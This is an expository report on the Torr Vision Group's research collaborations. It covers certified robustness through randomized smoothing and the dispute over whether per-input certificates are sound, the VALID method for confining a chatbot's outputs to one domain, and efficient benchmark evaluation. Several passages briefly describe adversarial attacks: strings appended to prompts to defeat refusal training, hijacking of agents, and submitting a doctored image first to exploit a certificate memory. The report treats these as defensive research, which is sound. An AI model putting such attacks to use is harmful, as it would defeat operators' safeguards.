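# Torr Vision Group's research partnerships with KAUST, Tübingen and Apart Research

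## The group, its collaborators and the people who connect them

Professor Philip Torr leads the Torr Vision Group (TVG), a machine learning research group in the University of Oxford's Department of Engineering Science. The group began in computer vision, the field concerned with extracting useful descriptions of the world from images and video. It now lists its two main areas of work as AI safety (the effort to keep AI systems from causing harm) and the use of AI in scientific research.

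Part of the group's work on safety and model testing came from collaborations with people elsewhere. Bernard Ghanem runs a lab at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia, and Matthias Bethge runs one in Tübingen, Germany. Samuel Albanie worked with both Tübingen and Oxford while at Cambridge. Fazl Barez linked the group to Apart Research, an AI safety research organisation, and later to the AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), an Oxford Martin School programme on the technical and policy sides of governing AI.

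### From computer vision to AI safety

Torr earned his doctorate in Oxford's Robotics Research Group and stayed three more years as a research fellow, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile *Philip Torr*. He then spent six years at Microsoft Research, first in Redmond and then in Cambridge, where he founded the vision side of its Machine Learning and Perception Group. He next took a chair at Oxford Brookes University, where his group started in 2005 as the Brookes Vision Group. The group moved with him to the University of Oxford in 2013.

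Torr is known mainly for his work in computer vision. He won the Marr Prize, the field's highest honour, in 1998, and the Royal Society elected him a Fellow in 2021 for his contributions to the field. Much of the group's earlier work concerned moving cameras. ELLIS Oxford, the Oxford unit of a European network of machine learning researchers, describes an emphasis on using cameras on drones, smart glasses or robots to reconstruct their surroundings in real time.

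The Torr Vision Group's turn towards safety has no exact date, but it was well under way by 2023, when the group had a researcher in charge of safety and was publishing theory on guarantees for neural networks. The group explains the change partly by the spread of deep learning, since many techniques that researchers developed for images also worked on other data, and partly by deployment, since its members became interested in whether systems were safe and reliable as the group's advances moved into real use. They also hold that safety is easier to reason about when it starts from concrete use cases, a view that favours systems people already use over hypothetical future ones. The University of Oxford department's *Computer Vision and Machine Learning* still describes the group's aim as research into "the mathematical theory of computer vision and artificial intelligence" and does not mention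 safety.

TVG's current safety work has two parts. The first aims to stop large generative models, which produce text or images, from producing harmful content, and to stop attackers from hijacking them. For this part the group wants methods with theoretical guarantees, and it tries its ideas out in projects such as a collaboration with the BBC on detecting deepfakes and factual errors in news. The second part deals with agents, which use such a model to plan and then act, for example by operating a computer or a website. Agents can do damage through their actions as well as their words, so methods that filter text can't be applied to them unchanged.

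Alongside its safety work, the group runs an ambitious programme in AI for science, ranging from drug discovery to systems meant to form hypotheses and carry out experiments with little supervision. Torr's latest large award, a fellowship he received in 2025, is also for AI in science. It supports an "AI Historian" for testing competing explanations of how societies endure, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Philip Torr*. The Torr Vision Group is of moderate size, listing four senior researchers, nine research fellows and 21 graduate students, as well as 56 people who have already finished doctorates there. In a group this size, one postdoctoral researcher with a strong line of work can noticeably shift the balance of topics.

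### The research problems

The group worked with KAUST on how to guarantee a model's behaviour under attack, and with Tübingen and Albanie on how to evaluate models efficiently and fairly. Its work with Barez and the organisations around him examined what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.

The attacks use adversarial inputs, which somebody has altered on purpose to make a model give a wrong or unwanted output. An attacker might change each pixel in a picture of a dog by an amount too small for a person to notice and still get an image classifier to label it as a cat. With a language model, the attacker might add text to a request that makes the model ignore its restrictions. A failed attack is weak evidence that a defence works, because the next attacker may try something else. A certificate is stronger evidence because it is a mathematical guarantee that a model's behaviour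 stays within a stated limit for every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried. The guarantee covers only that set, so a certificate for tiny changes to pixels gives no protection against an attacker who rotates the picture.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items on which researchers score and compare models. CIFAR10, for instance, tests whether a classifier can sort pictures into ten categories such as dogs and cats. Prabhu, Udandarao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Lifelong Model Evaluation in an Era of Rapid Progress*, describe how benchmarks become less reliable with use. Researchers test repeatedly on the same items and keep whatever scores well, so the models become specialised to those items and their scores gradually stop reflecting performance on the broader task. This overfitting affects a research community as well as a single model, because anyone with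 a new method has to beat rivals tuned to the benchmark over years and so has a reason to tune to it too. Larger and fresher tests would help, but they take more computation. Even MMLU, a standard test of language models, takes 24 hours for one model on a consumer-grade graphics processor. Fairness and efficiency therefore form a single research problem, since making a test fairer tends to make it slower to run.

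Researchers can learn from a benchmark score how often a model was right, but very little about why. Interpretability is the study of the computations inside a neural network that produce its outputs. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every number in it, but the numbers are unlabelled and there are often billions of them. The aims listed in the University of Oxford's profile *Fazl Barez* include finding the causes of harmful or unexpected behaviour and checking whether a model's reasoning faithfully reflects the underlying computation. The second aim matters because many language models write a chain of thought, intermediate reasoning text that comes before the answer, and readers may assume it is a true account of how the model reached that answer.

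### What "partnership" means here

Aside from grants, the partnerships consist of people writing papers together, supervising the same students and changing jobs. KAUST's Competitive Research Grant scheme has paid for joint work with Oxford, but there appear to be no signed agreements beyond grants. Oxford's engineering department lists companies such as Google, Microsoft, Sony and Huawei as the group's collaborators, and does not include KAUST, Tübingen or Apart Research.

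KAUST and Oxford both have formal agreements with other universities. KAUST's memorandum of understanding with University College London covers student entrepreneurship, academic programmes and bioengineering. Oxford has set up a joint AI centre for drug discovery with King Abdulaziz University, a Saudi university separate from KAUST, according to the Centre for Medicines Discovery's *New partnership with King Abdulaziz University aims to revolutionise drug discovery*. Neither agreement involves Torr's group or AI safety.

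The closest thing to an institutional framework on the Tübingen side is ELLIS, a European network that Bethge helped to initiate and that has a unit in Oxford. Its doctoral programme lets students work with supervisors in two places. But ELLIS includes many universities across Europe, and membership does not commit any two of them to a joint project.

That leaves the papers as the main evidence, but a name on a machine learning paper can stand for a year of work or for a few comments on a draft. Supervision credits are more informative. On the joint evaluation paper, Prabhu and colleagues credit equal supervision to Bethge in Tübingen, Albanie in Cambridge and Adel Bibi in Oxford. Torr is listed as an author without that credit. On this paper, at least, the senior Oxford link was Bibi, who had come to the group from KAUST.

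### From KAUST to Oxford

Ghanem received his PhD from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign in 2010. He is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at KAUST, where he heads the Image and Video Understanding Lab and chairs the Center of Excellence for Generative AI. Like Torr, he has a background in computer vision, and much of his work is on video and three-dimensional scenes. KAUST's profile *Bernard Ghanem* also lists the robustness and certification of neural networks among his interests, along with continual learning, which means training a model on a stream of new data instead of a fixed dataset.

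Bibi arrived at KAUST with a degree in electrical engineering from Kuwait University. He received his master's there in 2016 and his doctorate in 2020, both in Ghanem's lab and with him as adviser, according to KAUST's profile *Adel Bibi*. His early interests were mostly in vision, especially tracking objects through video. He joined Torr's group as a postdoctoral researcher in October 2020 and became a senior researcher after about a year, according to the University of Oxford's profile *Adel Bibi*. He also holds a junior research fellowship at Kellogg College.

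Bibi kept working with Ghanem after the move. He was joint first author of a 2023 paper on how to test continual learning in real time, which is in the Torr Vision Group's publication list and has Torr and Ghanem among its other authors. In the same year Bibi and Torr published, without Ghanem, a theory of certification for ensembles, which are groups of models that vote on an answer. By then Bibi was one of Oxford's own researchers in the subject, so it is hard to separate the partnership's work from the group's own.

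Guohao Li also moved from Ghanem's lab to Torr's a few years later. He completed his doctorate at KAUST under Ghanem's supervision in 2023, according to KAUST's profile *Guohao Li*, and then became a postdoctoral researcher with Torr. He has since left to found a company, Exient AI, but TVG still counts him as a collaborating research scientist.

### Between Oxford, Tübingen and Cambridge

Ameya Prabhu moved in the other direction, out of Oxford. He did his doctorate in Torr's group, advised by Bibi and Torr, and wrote in his thesis acknowledgements, dated February 2025, that he was about to move to Germany. The move must have overlapped with the end of his degree, because the final version of the joint evaluation paper, from November 2024, already lists addresses for him in both Tübingen and Oxford. The lab's page for the paper by Prabhu and colleagues lists him as a postdoc.

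Prabhu brought to Tübingen an interest in whether tests measure what they are meant to measure. In *Scalable Continual Deep Learning With Computational Cost Considerations*, Prabhu (2025) argues that researchers in continual learning had overestimated their progress. A deliberately crude method, which ignored most of the incoming data, matched or beat algorithms designed for continual learning. He also finds that a standard measure of how fast a model adapts may instead reward memorising irrelevant patterns. The crude method dates from 2020, well before he had any connection with Tübingen, so the interest was already present in Oxford.

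KAUST also played a part. Prabhu names Hasan Hammoud, who wrote the 2023 paper on continual learning with him and Ghanem, as his greatest influence, and recalls that Hammoud and another friend, Shashwat Goel, spent "several hundreds to thousands of hours on long videocalls" with him. In 2024, Ghanem won a Google research award for a project on rethinking how researchers set up and evaluate continual learning. Some of the same people worked on both guarantees and evaluation, so the work does not divide entirely into guarantees at KAUST and evaluation at Tübingen.

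Bethge, who took Prabhu on, is professor for computational neuroscience and machine learning at Tübingen. He also directs the Tübingen AI Center, which the university runs jointly with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Swiss Re's profile *Matthias Bethge* lists his main research interests as robust vision and neural decision making, so he too came to the evaluation of AI models from vision research. His group, the Bethge Lab, now describes its subject as agents that get better with use. Prabhu still publishes with him, most recently on a 2026 benchmark that tests whether AI agents can carry out the later stages of another model's training by themselves.

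Vishaal Udandarao, who shared first authorship of the evaluation paper with Prabhu, never held a post at Oxford. He took a master's degree at Cambridge in 2022 and began a doctorate that October, based jointly at Tübingen, Cambridge and ELLIS (Udandarao, 2026). He names Bethge and Albanie as his supervisors, which explains why Albanie, a Cambridge academic, is on a paper that otherwise looks like a project between Oxford and Tübingen. Udandarao's main interest is choosing better training data for models that handle both images and text, and he wrote a second 2024 paper on that subject with the same senior authors, including Torr and Bibi.

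The evaluation paper lists Albanie's affiliation as Cambridge, where he was an assistant professor. He has since left academia. The profile *Samuel Albanie* from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists him as a staff research scientist at Google DeepMind working on scalable oversight. Scalable oversight is the problem of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks too hard or too numerous for them to check unaided.

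### Barez's two posts

Barez's link with TVG was different because he held senior posts at both TVG and Apart Research for a time. Around the end of 2023, he described himself as a research fellow leading safety research at TVG and as co-director and head of research at Apart. A collaboration between the two organisations could therefore begin with him alone.

Barez has left both posts. He now leads the Technical Safety Governance Lab at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), according to the Oxford Martin School's profile *Dr Fazl Barez*, and TVG lists him as a collaborating research scientist. His new lab belongs to the same engineering department as Torr's group. He runs it with Robert Trager, a co-director of AIGI. At least one doctoral student, Chandler Smith, is listed as both a TVG student and an AIGI affiliate.

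## Guarantees against adversarial inputs: the work with KAUST

In 2020, Torr's group and Ghanem's lab worked together on image classifiers. Researchers had proposed many ways to train classifiers to resist adversarial inputs, but stronger attacks then broke a good number of them. Exact verification, which works through the network's own equations, avoided this cycle but worked only on networks with up to three hidden layers, as Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues noted in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2020). Randomized smoothing handles far larger networks because it runs the network many times instead of analysing its internals.

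### How smoothing yields a guarantee

An averaged classifier, g, can be built from a classifier f and deployed in its place. To classify an image x, g makes many copies of x, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs f on them all and averages the answers. A small adversarial change to x affects g much less than f, because g's answer depends on many points around x, and a small shift in x changes the distribution of those points only slightly.

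Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out in 2019 exactly how far the cloud can shift. They proved that g keeps its answer for every input within a distance R of x, where

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here R is the certified radius and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. p_A is the probability that f gives its most common answer on a noisy copy, and p_B is the probability that it gives its second most common answer. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

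The reasoning is easiest to follow with two classes, where p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The proof uses only how often f gives each answer around x, so it must hold even for the worst f that fits those frequencies. That f has a flat boundary, with one answer on x's side and the other beyond it. Since a share p_A of the noisy copies lands on x's side, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p_A) away from x. If an attacker moves x by less than that, x stays on the same side, and so do more than half of its noisy copies.

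In practice p_A isn't known exactly, so Alfarra and colleagues followed the usual procedure and estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. This leaves a chance of at most 0.001 that a given certificate is wrong. Each certificate also covers only small changes. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a radius of 0.5 (with values scaled from 0 to 1) covers changing one of them by half its range, or all of them by about two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

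The σ that gives the largest certified radius varies from picture to picture. Suppose that f correctly classifies 99% of a picture's noisy copies at σ = 0.25, 90% at σ = 0.5 and 70% at σ = 1. With two classes, the certified radii are about 0.58, 0.64 and 0.52, so σ = 0.5 is best. For a harder picture, f might correctly classify 80% of the copies at σ = 0.25 and only 60% at σ = 0.5. The radii are then about 0.21 and 0.13, so σ = 0.25 is better. Yet the standard practice was to fix one σ for the whole dataset.

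### Choosing the noise for each image

Alfarra and colleagues, a team of four that included Torr and Ghanem, let σ vary with the input. They presented the work at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2022. Their method starts from the σ used in training, runs the network on a noisy copy of the image and computes the radius that would result. It then works out whether slightly more or less noise would enlarge the radius, moves σ in that direction and repeats. This is gradient ascent on a single number, and it doesn't change the network. The method draws the 100,000 copies for the certificate only after the search ends. The search adds about 0.2 seconds to the 1.6 seconds that a CIFAR10 image already needed.

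The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a radius of at least a given size. For networks trained using the method of Cohen and colleagues, choosing the noise per image raised certified accuracy on CIFAR10 at radius 0.5 from 40.1% to 47.8% without retraining. It reached 50.4% when Alfarra and colleagues also chose the noise per image during training. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the corresponding figures were 49.0%, 53.6% and 58.4%. The larger radii came with a small loss of accuracy on unaltered CIFAR10 images, from 79.9% to 77.2% in the version without retraining.

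Choosing σ this way breaks the proof. The formula for R relies on g using the same noise at x and at neighbouring points. If the system searches for a new σ at a neighbouring point, it is in effect running a different classifier there, which may give a different answer inside the certified radius.

Alfarra and colleagues fixed this by adding a memory that stores every input the system has seen, along with its answer and its certified ball (all the points within the certified radius). If a new input falls inside an old ball but would get a different answer, the system gives it the old answer and trims the new ball to fit inside the old one. If the new input lies outside the old ball but the two balls overlap and have different answers, the system shrinks the new ball until they no longer overlap. Stored balls with different answers therefore never overlap.

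In a follow-up paper, *ANCER*, Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) replaced the balls with ellipsoids. A classifier may tolerate large changes to some pixels and hardly any to others, but a certified ball can extend only as far as the smallest change that alters the classification. They gave each colour value its own noise level and searched for the certified ellipsoid with the largest volume. On CIFAR10 at radius 0.5, the best certified accuracy rose from 66% to 77%, even though they counted only the largest ball that fits inside each ellipsoid. They ran the baselines themselves, so these percentages can't be compared with those in the earlier paper. Certifying an image took 2.7 seconds, compared with 1.6 with fixed noise, and the method still needed the memory. Eiras and colleagues thought it best suited to offline uses where speed isn't critical.

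### Whether the certificates hold

Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) objected that methods of this kind lacked formal guarantees. They argued from the worst-case classifier, whose boundary is flat when x and its neighbour use equal noise but round when the noise levels differ. A round boundary is much more damaging in high dimensions.

Changing the noise level between x and a neighbour can flip the averaged answer even if the neighbour is identical to x. Noise with σ = 0.5 on a CIFAR10 image has a length of about 0.5 × √3072, or 27.7, and rarely differs from that by more than 1. Noise with σ = 0.45 has a length of about 24.9. Suppose a classifier gives one answer inside a ball of radius 26.3 around x and another outside it. Nearly all the noisy copies fall outside the ball at the first noise level and inside it at the second, so the averaged answer flips.

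Súkeník and colleagues turned this into a threshold. On CIFAR10 with p_A = 0.999, no certificate at x can cover a neighbour whose noise level is less than 0.953 times that of x. If x uses σ = 0.5, every point within the claimed radius has to use at least 0.477. For ImageNet the ratio is 0.994. A certificate of any useful size needs the levels to be even closer. The search that Alfarra and colleagues used does nothing to keep the noise levels of neighbouring points this close, and its result depends partly on chance because it mostly used one noisy copy per step.

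Alfarra and colleagues added the memory in a revision, and Súkeník and colleagues addressed both versions. Against the version without a memory, they gave a counterexample in two dimensions. A classifier returns 1 inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin and 0 everywhere else. At the point (50, 0), more noise keeps enlarging the computed radius, so a long enough search certifies the answer 0 within a radius well above 50, which includes the origin. But at the origin, a search that starts from σ = 0.25 settles on weak noise and the answer is 1, so the certificate is false and the early version is unsound. Alfarra and colleagues had themselves pointed out the underlying flaw when they introduced the memory.

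Súkeník and colleagues accepted that the memory prevents direct contradictions within one session, but they objected that it makes answers depend on the order in which inputs arrive. An attacker could exploit this by submitting a doctored image before anybody submits the original. If the system gets the doctored image wrong and certifies a ball that includes the original, the original will get the same wrong answer. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledged the dependence on order, but replied that they found no overlapping balls with different answers in any of their experiments, so the order had made no difference. That is reassuring about their reported figures, but it is weak evidence about attacks, because the test images lie far apart and none was made by an attacker.

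The system also gets slower and needs more storage over time, because the memory grows with every input and it has to compare each new input with everything stored there. Eiras and colleagues suggested faster lookup methods, and pointed out that operators could reset the memory whenever they update the model. But a reset would cancel every guarantee issued before it. The guarantees are also local to each memory, so two phones running the same classifier with separate memories could give different predictions inside a radius that one of them had certified.

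The most serious complaint is that the formula for R no longer matters, because if the memory enforces the guarantee, the radius could be any number. Súkeník and colleagues estimated that a system could give each of CIFAR10's 10,000 test images a radius of 4 or 5 without any conflicts. Such a system would beat every published method on certified accuracy, but the result would be meaningless. Alfarra and colleagues had argued that with arbitrarily large radii, later inputs would fall into existing balls and receive wrong answers, but the test set is too sparse for that to happen.

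On balance, the critics have the stronger case. The memory makes the certificate valid, but only for one running system with its own history, whereas a fixed-noise certificate holds for anyone who runs the same classifier with the same noise. The rise from 40.1% to 47.8% is weak evidence of greater robustness because the two figures refer to different guarantees.

Súkeník and colleagues also built a version with full guarantees, in which the noise varies only slowly from one image to the next. It beat fixed noise at the lower values of σ, was generally worse at the highest, and was too numerically unstable for ImageNet. They concluded that choosing the noise per input has limited potential to improve on fixed noise.

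### From images to language models

Certified balls are of little use for a chatbot because an attacker can type anything, and a guarantee that covers only prompts close to some harmless prompt leaves out most attacks. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) therefore limit the model's output, whatever the prompt. Bibi, Torr and Ghanem were co-authors, and Emde did part of the work as an intern at KAUST. Their example is a health service's chatbot that should stick to health questions, even when somebody asks for help with tax fraud and appends a string of characters that defeats its refusal training.

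Their method, VALID, uses two language models. L is the capable model that answers users. G is a much smaller guide trained only on text from the permitted domain, and it never sees the user's prompt. Given a prompt x, L proposes a response y that is N tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). The system compares how probable y is under each model and accepts it if

log₂( L(y|x) / G(y) ) ≤ kN,

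where k is a threshold set by the operator. Otherwise it discards y and asks L for another response. After T failed tries it declines to answer.

The guarantee follows in a few steps. Pick any response y and let the attacker choose the prompt. On a single try, L proposes y with probability L(y|x). If the ratio is over the threshold, the system discards y, and the user has no chance of seeing it. If the ratio is within the threshold, then rearranging the inequality gives L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y), which caps the chance that y gets out on that try. There are at most T tries. Adding up their caps gives a bound for the whole system, M:

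M(y|x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y).

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the bound holds for every prompt, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. An attacker usually tries to make L very likely to produce the forbidden text, but that raises the ratio and gets the text rejected.

If an off-topic response has 20 tokens and G gives each a probability of 1/256, or 2⁻⁸, then G(y) is 2⁻¹⁶⁰. With k = 5 and T = 1, the bound is 2¹⁰⁰ × 2⁻¹⁶⁰ = 2⁻⁶⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁹. For an on-topic response of the same length, with a probability of 1/8 per token, the bound is 2⁴⁰. No probability exceeds 1, so the bound doesn't restrict that response, which is what the operator wants.

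Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. They set k so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic responses. In all three domains, 95% of the off-topic test responses then had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰. For the medical test, they paired Llama 3 8B, an openly available model with eight billion parameters, with a guide about one fortieth of its size. Llama alone scored 73.4% on PubMedQA, a benchmark of biomedical research questions. They then counted an answer only if it was correct and the system would also have let the full reference answer through. The score was 66.7%, a modest drop, when no off-topic test response could have a bound above 10⁻⁵, and 47.7%, about a third lower than Llama alone, when the limit was 10⁻¹⁰.

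The main gap is that the bound applies to one exact response at a time. Emde and colleagues describe an operator who handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden response a year, and they recommend a bound of about 10⁻⁹. That is about right for a single response, but people can word advice on tax fraud in very many ways. If there were 10¹² wordings, each with a bound of 10⁻¹⁰, the bounds would add up to 100, which puts no useful limit on the chance of seeing one of them. Emde and colleagues recognised that a guarantee for the whole forbidden set would require this sum, and that nobody can compute it. They settled for the worst single response in a finite sample of off-topic text.

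VALID also can't check whether a response fits the question, because the guide model G doesn't take the prompt as input. A tax chatbot's guide might accept "once a year" as an answer to how often someone should shower, because the same words are a good answer about tax returns. A small guide may also fail to distinguish a sentence from its opposite. A medical chatbot could therefore give dangerous medical advice without violating its certificate. Emde and colleagues acknowledged this, and described the method as suited to keeping a model from discussing other topics, not to giving it good values.

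In 2025, certificates for language models were still narrow in scope. According to Emde and colleagues, earlier work mostly covered text classification or small substitutions in a given prompt, and no existing guardrail guaranteed protection against future attacks. Their method covers all prompts, but it needs a well-defined domain and access to the main model's probabilities.

### KAUST's grants and the move to agents

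KAUST funded part of this research. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledged its award ORA-CRG10-2021-4648, whose number suggests a 2021 grant from the Competitive Research Grant (CRG) scheme. They released the first version of their paper in 2020, so the collaboration began before this award. KAUST's Center of Excellence for Generative AI partly funded the work of Emde and colleagues, who also had British funding.

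Bibi won a newer CRG for a 36-month project with Ghanem on making AI agents operate safely and reliably, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers secure major international funding for AI safety and cybersecurity*. The grant supports Bibi's research programme and one postdoctoral researcher. In June 2026, Oxford advertised a one-year post in TVG with KAUST funding, probably from the same grant (*Postdoctoral Research Assistant in Machine Learning*, 2026). The researcher will stress-test agents, study how attackers might hijack them, and develop "practical safeguards and certification strategies".

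The group hopes to develop certification for agents but has not yet done so. VALID's bound would not apply directly, because it limits the probability of a single piece of text, and a series of commands can be harmful even if each one looks harmless.

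## Measuring models cheaply and fairly: the work with Tübingen and Samuel Albanie

This work built on two papers with KAUST, whose authors included Prabhu, Bibi, Torr and Ghanem. Both appeared in 2023 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, and dealt with continual learning. Researchers in that field usually limited how much old data a method could store, but not how long it could train. In *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) pointed out that storing one standard dataset costs about six cents a month, while a single training run on it costs about $100. When they gave every method the same computing budget, none did better than training on a uniform random sample of all the data seen so far.

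In *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning*, Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues (2023) tested methods on a stream of 39 million dated photographs that continued while models trained, so slow methods had to make predictions with out-of-date models. A simple baseline that stores and replays recent images beat every published method they tried. It still did when they slowed the stream for methods that needed more computation and gave the baseline as much computation as the others.

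Unlike the earlier work on training methods, the two 2024 papers with Tübingen and Albanie are about the general evaluation of finished models. Neither tests for harmful behaviour, and their contribution to AI safety is indirect.

### Benchmarks that grow

To counter overfitting, Prabhu and colleagues proposed replacing the fixed benchmark with a lifelong one, a pool of test items that people keep adding to. They built two by merging existing test sets, which include photographs from search engines and pictures from image generators. Lifelong-CIFAR10 has 1.69 million images in the ten CIFAR10 categories, and Lifelong-ImageNet has 1.98 million. More than half of Lifelong-CIFAR10 comes from one older collection of deliberately degraded pictures, so it is less varied than one might expect from its size.

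Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge that neither pool grows yet. They made the pools large to study how much computation testing takes, and their experiments measured this and the accuracy of a method that needs less. They have argued, but not yet shown, that a growing pool reduces overfitting.

Running 31,250 classifiers on all of Lifelong-CIFAR10 requires about 53 billion predictions, which take roughly 140 days on one graphics processor (GPU). Running only 167 models on Lifelong-ImageNet took another 40 GPU days, and each new model or image adds to the computing time.

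### How Sort & Search works

Prabhu and colleagues based their solution, Sort & Search, on computerised exams such as the GRE, which estimate a candidate's ability from a few well-chosen questions. This invented table shows whether four earlier models classified each of eight images correctly (1) or incorrectly (0).

| Image | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Number right | New model: tested | New model: predicted | New model: true result |
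|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | | 0 | 0 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | | 0 | 1 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sorting step orders the images from easy to hard by how many earlier models got them right. The method then tests a new model on a few images spaced evenly down the list, here B, D, F and H. It searches for the cut-off that best fits the results, on the assumption that the model gets every image before the cut-off right and every image after it wrong.

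To find the cut-off, the method goes down the tested images, adding 1 for each right answer and subtracting 1 for each wrong one. Here the running total is 1, 2, 1, 0. The errors at any cut-off are the wrong answers above it and the right answers below it. Their number equals the number of right answers in the sample minus the running total at that point, so the best cut-off is where the running total peaks. In this example, that is after D, halfway down the sample. The method then cuts the whole list at its halfway point and predicts that the new model gets A to D right and E to H wrong.

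In the last column, the new model gets four images right, so the predicted accuracy of 50% is correct. But the predictions for C and G are wrong, which is a 25% error on individual images. Prabhu and colleagues report this stricter error because an estimate of overall accuracy can be exactly right even if every individual prediction is wrong.

The same procedure handles new images if one swaps the table's rows and columns. It ranks the models by accuracy, runs a sample of them on the new image and looks for the point in the ranking where they start to get it right. On Lifelong-CIFAR10, 64 of the 31,250 models were enough to bring the error below 15%.

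### What the saving buys

For the main experiment, Prabhu and colleagues sorted Lifelong-CIFAR10 using 6,000 randomly chosen models and predicted the results of the other 25,250. On Lifelong-ImageNet they sorted with 50 models and predicted the results of 117. Testing each new model on 2,048 images cut the computation from 180 GPU days to 5 GPU hours, a nearly thousandfold reduction. That figure excludes the full results needed for sorting, which would take about 39 GPU days at the same rates. This extra computation is needed only once, though, and can be reduced by sorting with fewer models. Using 10 models instead of 50 to sort Lifelong-ImageNet raised the error by only about two percentage points.

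The error levelled off at about 16% of images on Lifelong-CIFAR10 and 13% on Lifelong-ImageNet. Someone who knew a model's exact accuracy but not which images were hard would get 40% to 50% wrong, so the ranking provides a lot of information.

It is less clear that anyone needs Sort & Search to compare models. A plain random sample of 2,048 images, with no sorting, gives a model's overall accuracy to within about two percentage points 19 times out of 20. When Prabhu and colleagues used Sort & Search to rank the 25,250 models, the correlation with the true ranking was about 0.5, which they call high. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the method puts a random pair of models in the right order about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance.

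The method's main output is a prediction for each image, and the single ranking severely restricts these predictions. Two new models can differ only in where their cut-offs fall, so the method always predicts that the better one gets right everything the weaker one does. It can't show that one model is good at sketches and another at blurred photographs.

The method fails worst when a new model finds different images hard. If a model gets images A to D wrong and E to H right, a cut-off before the first of the four tested images fits exactly as well as one after the last, so the method could predict an accuracy of 0% or 100% when the truth is 50%. Testing more images doesn't help. Prabhu and colleagues separated the error caused by testing too few images from the error caused by the ranking itself. They found that the first had almost vanished after 100 to 1,000 images, and nearly all the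 remaining error came from models that didn't follow the common order.

They looked for groups of models with their own rankings among the 167 ImageNet models and found none. Every pair of models was positively correlated, and the only outliers were weak models whose answers were close to random. This supports a single ranking for image classifiers, but they warned that other tasks might be different. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) found that, as expected, a related method got significantly worse as the new model's answers agreed less with those of the earlier models the method relied on.

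This limits what Sort & Search can do for safety testing. Safety evaluators often care about rare failures, and if a model fails on one prompt in 10,000, a sample of 2,048 has only about a one in five chance of containing any failures. The ranking can't make up for this, because it relies on new models failing where old ones did. Sort & Search is more useful for routine monitoring, where an evaluator can run the full test after noticing a shift in a model's general performance.

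### Whether "zero-shot" tests are what they seem

The other 2024 paper questioned zero-shot tests, a popular kind of test in which a model has to handle categories without having been given labelled training examples of them. CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures from the web with their captions, does this by checking which of several captions best fits a new picture. Its training data may already include thousands of captioned pictures of the concepts being tested, so good results may not mean that it can generalise to unfamiliar ones.

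In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often concepts from test sets appear in training data. They listed 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets, using category names for classification and the nouns in captions or prompts for the other tasks. They then searched for these concepts in five training datasets, the largest with about 400 million image-caption pairs. The paper had the same senior authors as the Sort & Search paper, and KAUST money supported Bibi's part in both.

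Captions often don't describe their pictures, so a word search alone would miscount the pairs that contain a concept. Udandarao and colleagues indexed the words in every caption, ran a separate image-tagging model over the pictures, and counted a pair only if both the caption and the picture contained the concept. Depending on the dataset, the caption and picture had no concept in common in 5% to 36% of pairs.

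They compared these counts with the performance of 34 models, 10 of them versions of CLIP and 24 of them image generators. On average, performance rose in a straight line with the logarithm of frequency:

performance ≈ a + b · log₁₀(number of training examples).

The constants a and b depend on the model and the task. If b were 8 percentage points, going from 100 pictures of a concept to 1,000 would add 8 points of accuracy, and reaching 10,000 would add another 8. This is the "exponential data" of the title. It matters because over two thirds of the concepts appeared at almost negligible rates, and the same ones tended to be rare in every dataset.

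Common concepts may also have more training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures, and this resemblance, rather than frequency, could explain why models perform better on them. To test this, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million image-caption pairs most similar to the test sets from a dataset of 200 million and examined a model trained on the rest. Its performance fell substantially, but the trend remained. The trend also held for models trained on 30 million artificial pairs with a different mix of concepts. Neither control varied the number of pictures of one concept while holding everything else fixed, so the word "determines" in the paper's subtitle is a little strong.

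They also built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as eggnog and the wormsnake. All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points. The gap was closing among larger models, where each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts.

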